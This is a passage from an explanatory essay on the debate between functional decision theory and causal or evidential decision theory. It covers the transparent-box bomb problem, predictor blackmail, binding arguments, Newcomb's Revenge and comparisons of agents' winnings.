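| Take the left box | L × 10⁻²⁴ | L |
| Take the right box | about $100 | $100 |

Before she looks, taking the left box is the better policy unless L, the value she places on her life, is more than $10²⁶. If L is $10 million, the expected loss from taking the left box is far less than a cent. After she has seen the bomb, taking the right box is better if L is more than $100.

MacAskill bases an objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each act will result in should choose the act with the best result. The agent knows that taking one box means death and taking the other costs $100. MacAskill considers FDT's advice here much less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

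Part of the dispute is about the graph. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and one commenter pointed out that this could change FDT's advice. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box for free, so the predictor should have predicted "left" and planted no bomb. An agent who sees a bomb can then infer that something went wrong. The graph has no arrow from what she does after seeing the bomb to the prediction, so even an FDT agent pays $100 and lives. A fuller description of the predictor could settle this. Schwarz's example of the man whose father also followed FDT raises a similar question, because FDT's advice to him depends on whether he and his father share a node.

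Suppose that the simulated agent did see a bomb. Both sides can then accept a graph with an arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction, but they still disagree about what she should do. A causal theorist says that she should do what is best in the situation she is in. An FDT agent evaluates her decision function across all the situations it might have led to, including the far more likely one with no bomb. More facts about the predictor would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what rationality requires.

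Demski compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. He also wants a decision problem to include a procedure by which agents come to face it, so that we can judge their strategies by how they do under the whole procedure. In game-theoretic terms, taking the left box is part of the best overall strategy, while taking the right box is part of a strategy that is best from each point onwards.

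The comparison with gambling misses an important difference, which is that a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, while the agent hasn't yet touched either box and can still avoid the loss for $100. Demski has to answer that an agent who would avoid the loss at this point could almost never have had the free box. The two sides dispute whether that matters to her now.

The answer may also depend on what she cares about. If the simulation sees what she sees, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. The same commenter imagined an agent who cares only about what happens to herself. She should take the right box, because the left box will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist whatever she chooses. An agent who also cares about the real person outside the simulation has a reason to choose the left box, because choosing it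 makes it likely that this person never faces a bomb.

### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

Dying for a principle is an extreme example, but Schwarz makes a similar objection with a much smaller sacrifice. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people demands a single payment of $1 from someone whose indiscretion would ruin him if it came out. The victim is certain never to face such a situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", so of course the victim should pay.

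*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* defends the refusal by comparing a near-certain loss of $1 with a one in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) chance of losing $1,000,000. FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens damage of $1,000,000. If there is a 0.09% chance that she blackmails an agent who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, so the agent pays. (Their paper mistakenly gives the second figure as 0.011%.) With Schwarz's $1 demand and a loss of $1,000,000, FDT would recommend paying if the chance were above one in a million.

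These calculations make FDT's advice precise, but they don't answer Schwarz, who accepts that some blackmailers are reliable enough for the example. Schwarz also finds it odd that, in FDT's evaluation, most of the value of refusing comes from situations in which the agent isn't blackmailed and so doesn't refuse anything. Those benefits come from being disposed to refuse, rather than from the act of refusing.

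Schwarz suggests that designers could also make agents resist blackmail by giving them different desires. A man with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit, so he should refuse even under CDT. This may explain why people often act in line with FDT, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about the money.

### Would she have bound herself?

Defenders of FDT reply to such cases with arguments about rationality, not the graph. One argument is that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to take only one of the transparent boxes if they knew in advance that they would face them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. FDT agents do this without needing advance notice or paying for a binding contract. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that using a correct theory should be rational by that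 theory's own standard, whereas by CDT's standard, its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind.

Some causal theorists accept that consequence. MacAskill suggests using CDT's standard to judge persons and acts separately. On this view, it can be best to be someone who pays the driver even though paying is irrational. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes binding from deciding. An agent who has bound herself carries out her plan without making a further decision. If she has no way to bind herself, the fact that she would have welcomed one doesn't show what she should decide.

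*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the reason to pay the driver or take the left box is something like cooperation with one's past self, rather than part of decision theory. The advice stays the same, but a causal theorist could then regard following it as keeping faith with one's past self, and ask how much that is worth when it means dying.

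Another argument starts from the common assumption in economics that free information can't leave a rational agent expecting to do worse. An EDT agent violates this assumption when the boxes are transparent. If she looks, she takes both boxes and can expect $11,000. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor knows it, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, so she takes one box and can expect $990,000. She would therefore pay a great deal for the blindfold. An FDT agent takes one box with or without the blindfold.

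This result is more awkward for EDT than for CDT, since a CDT agent takes both boxes even without seeing what is in them. It isn't decisive against EDT, though, because the usual assumption about information is safest when nobody else responds to how the agent will use it, and here the predictor does. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, discusses an argument about information that favours taking both boxes. In the ordinary problem, a friend has looked into the opaque box, and whatever the friend saw, the agent would prefer to take both boxes if she knew it too. This step fails under FDT, because an FDT agent would still leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that box B is full.

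### Who ends up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers end up with more money. They suggest it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopted the "correct" theory and became poorer.

Who ends up richer depends on which agents we compare. Suppose 1,000 FDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents face the transparent boxes, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

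| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number who see a full box B | 990 | 10 |
| Average winnings of those who see it full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Average winnings of those who see it empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average winnings of the whole group | $990,010 | $11,000 |

FDT agents are much richer as a group, but among agents who have seen the same thing, they never do better than CDT agents and sometimes do worse. The bomb case has the same pattern. Schwarz prefers to compare agents who face the same choice, however they came to face it. He admits he has no proof that this is the right comparison, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no neutral proof for their own comparison either.

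The causal theorist says the whole group is poor because the predictor rewards irrational people. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* says it is obvious that being rational may not pay in a world rigged against rational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such worlds are possible. For example, someone could reward only people who always choose the alphabetically first option, and that wouldn't make choosing that way rational. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because the predictor rewards anyone who will predictably take one box, however they reach that decision.

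They therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, in a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent would, the outcome depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent always loses.

Schwarz tests the idea with a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. The agent can again take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. This time a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem. If the predictions are always right, an agent who would take one box in the original gets $1,000, and an agent who would take both gets $1,001,000.

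| | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take one box in the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Would take both boxes in the original | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

If people face Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge equally often, two-boxers come out slightly ahead. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, Newcomb's Revenge is unfair because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between the two problems, since each demon gives a million to people with a particular disposition. A causal theorist can add that Newcomb's Problem isn't fair either, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

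A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, while demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. This is a good practical reason to be someone who pays the driver, but it makes the case for FDT depend on how common each kind of predictor is. MacAskill similarly concludes that the theory he would want the beloved daughter to follow depends on the world she will live in. If that world burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed a different theory.
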